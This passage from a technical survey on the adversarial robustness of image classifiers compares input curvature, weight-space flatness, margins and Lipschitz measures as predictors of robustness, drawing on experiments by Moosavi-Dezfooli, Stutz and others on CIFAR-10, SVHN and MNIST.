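The left side is the familiar second-order formula, with the loss in place of the margin. It allows for a perturbation that meets the steepest slope and the strongest curvature at once. The right side is the distance at which the loss reaches the threshold when an attacker moves along $u$ or $-u$, whichever slopes upward. The nearest adversarial example is at most that far away.

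For example, let $\|g\|=1$, $c=1$ and $g\cdot u=0.5$. The radius lies between 0.62 and 0.78 when the curvature is 2, and between 0.27 and 0.29 when it is 20. Both limits fall, so within this approximation higher curvature makes the classifier more fragile if the other quantities stay the same.

The upper and lower limits coincide if the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.90 after further training on attacked images. At 0.90, the upper limit is at most 11% above the lower one. Neither limit is guaranteed to hold for a real network, because the curvature can change between the input and the boundary.

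The Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero almost everywhere, so curvature was measured by how much the gradient of the loss changed over a short, finite distance. Training on attacked images greatly reduced this curvature on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos.

Attacks gave further evidence that the loss had become more nearly linear. If the loss is almost linear, the gradient at the input already points in nearly the best direction, so further attack steps add little. At an L-infinity perturbation size of 4/255, the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.0% under a single-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the two figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

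That is still a correlation, since training on attacked images might reduce curvature as a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore trained networks to have lower curvature without training them to classify attacked images correctly. They took ordinary networks and trained them for 20 further passes through the data, with a penalty on the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away. The table shows accuracy under PGD, with the figures for adversarial training taken from earlier work.

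| Network and data | L-infinity size | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 12/255 | 0.9% | 28.4% | 33% |

The penalty had a cost. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. For the WideResNet, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack lowered it to 44.5%. AutoAttack, a stronger attack that did not exist yet, might lower these figures, but the improvement is probably real. Singla and Feizi penalized a proved bound on curvature, which also raised accuracy under attack, although on MNIST, a much easier dataset.

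Reducing curvature therefore seems to cause some of the improvement in robustness, but perhaps not all of it, because a penalty that keeps the gradient steady could also make the gradient smaller. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining shortfall against adversarial training might come from higher-order effects or imperfect tuning.

Penalties on the loss's slope at the input and on its curvature both work to limit how steep the loss can get nearby. Xu and colleagues argue, however, that small slopes matter and linearity does not, because the loss around two images looked flat rather than linear in their robust network.

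### Curvature in the weights

The 2026 flatness bound uses a different Hessian, which describes how the slope of the loss changes when the network's weights change, not when the input image changes. Evidence about input curvature therefore can't support a claim about flatness in the weights.

If normalisation layers cancel the effect of doubling all of a network's weights, the curvature in the weights falls to a quarter, but the input curvature stays the same.

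In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found that scaling an adversarially trained ResNet-18 changed the largest eigenvalue of its weight Hessian without affecting its robustness. The eigenvalue was 1,990 in the original network, 505 after scaling up, and 7,936 after scaling down. Across their networks, the largest eigenvalue also did not correlate with adversarial robustness. Zhang and Louis recommend that researchers check proposed measures for this kind of fragility.

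Stutz and colleagues therefore designed a measure that does not change under such scaling. They randomly perturbed each layer's weights by up to half the layer's norm, attacked the pictures again for each altered network, and recorded how much the loss on attacked pictures rose. A smaller rise means a flatter loss. Across adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, flatter networks had a lower loss under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.54 when they searched for the worst change to the weights instead of averaging over random ones.

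This result does not support the flatness bound, which concerns the loss on unaltered images. Stutz and colleagues write that the flatness of this loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness.

Even flatness of the loss under attack may mostly reflect how much a network has overfit. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new pictures late in training, while still becoming more robust on training pictures. Stutz and colleagues grouped their networks by final error under AutoAttack. The average error was 54.3% in the most robust group and 61.0% in the least robust, and changing the weights raised the loss three times as much in the least robust group. Stopping training early reduced the two errors to 53.6% and 54.4%, so the difference almost disappeared.

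They also tested training methods meant to find flatter solutions. One of them, which trains against harmful changes to the weights as well as to the pictures, reduced the error from 62.8% to 54.3%. Stopping ordinary adversarial training early reduced it almost as much, to 54.6%. Another method, Entropy-SGD, produced the flattest loss in their main comparison, with an error of 58.6%. Noisy labels and more varied training pictures also made the loss flatter and the networks more robust, although neither method aims at flatness. These results are consistent with flatness improving robustness, but they do not separate its effect from that of less overfitting.

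In the larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, most measures of weight flatness predicted the generalization gap poorly. The rise in loss under the worst change to the weights had a correlation of $-0.07$ with the gap and 0.18 with robust accuracy, so sharper networks were, if anything, slightly more robust. The random-perturbation measure of Stutz and colleagues correlated more strongly with robust accuracy, at 0.42 in absolute value. Its correlation with the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.15 in absolute value when Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a low loss on attacked training images.

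The table lists the results by property. Values of $\tau$ from Kim and colleagues are correlations with robust accuracy on test images.

| Property | Bound that contains it | Correlation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | All the margin-based certificates | Within a network, 0.68 to 0.85 in 30 of 32 cases (Ngnawé and colleagues); between networks, −0.14 on unaltered images (Kim and colleagues) | Scaling the scores changes the margin but not the true radius |
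| Gradient at the input | Second-order certificate | −0.17 (Kim and colleagues) | No significant gain established on complex data by 2018 (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) |
| Local Lipschitz constant | Local Lipschitz certificate | −0.40 (Kim and colleagues) | Penalty raised MNIST accuracy under attack from 2% to 97% (Xu and colleagues) |
| Layer norms | Product bound | −0.15 (Kim and colleagues) | Strongest settings lowered robust accuracy in 16 of 16 cases (Liang and Huang) |
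| Compressibility | Bound by Barsbey and colleagues | More compressible networks were less robust | Same result when a penalty caused the compressibility |
| Input curvature | Second-order certificate; two-sided bound | Lower after training on attacked images (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | Penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 0% to as much as 41% (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) |
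| Weight curvature | Flatness bound of 2026, through the Hessian trace | None for the largest eigenvalue (Stutz and colleagues) | Rescaling changed the eigenvalue about fourfold but not robustness (Stutz and colleagues) |
| Flatness of the loss under attack | None of the certificates | 0.85 with a lower loss under attack (Stutz and colleagues) | Flatter training helped, but early stopping gave a similar gain (Stutz and colleagues) |
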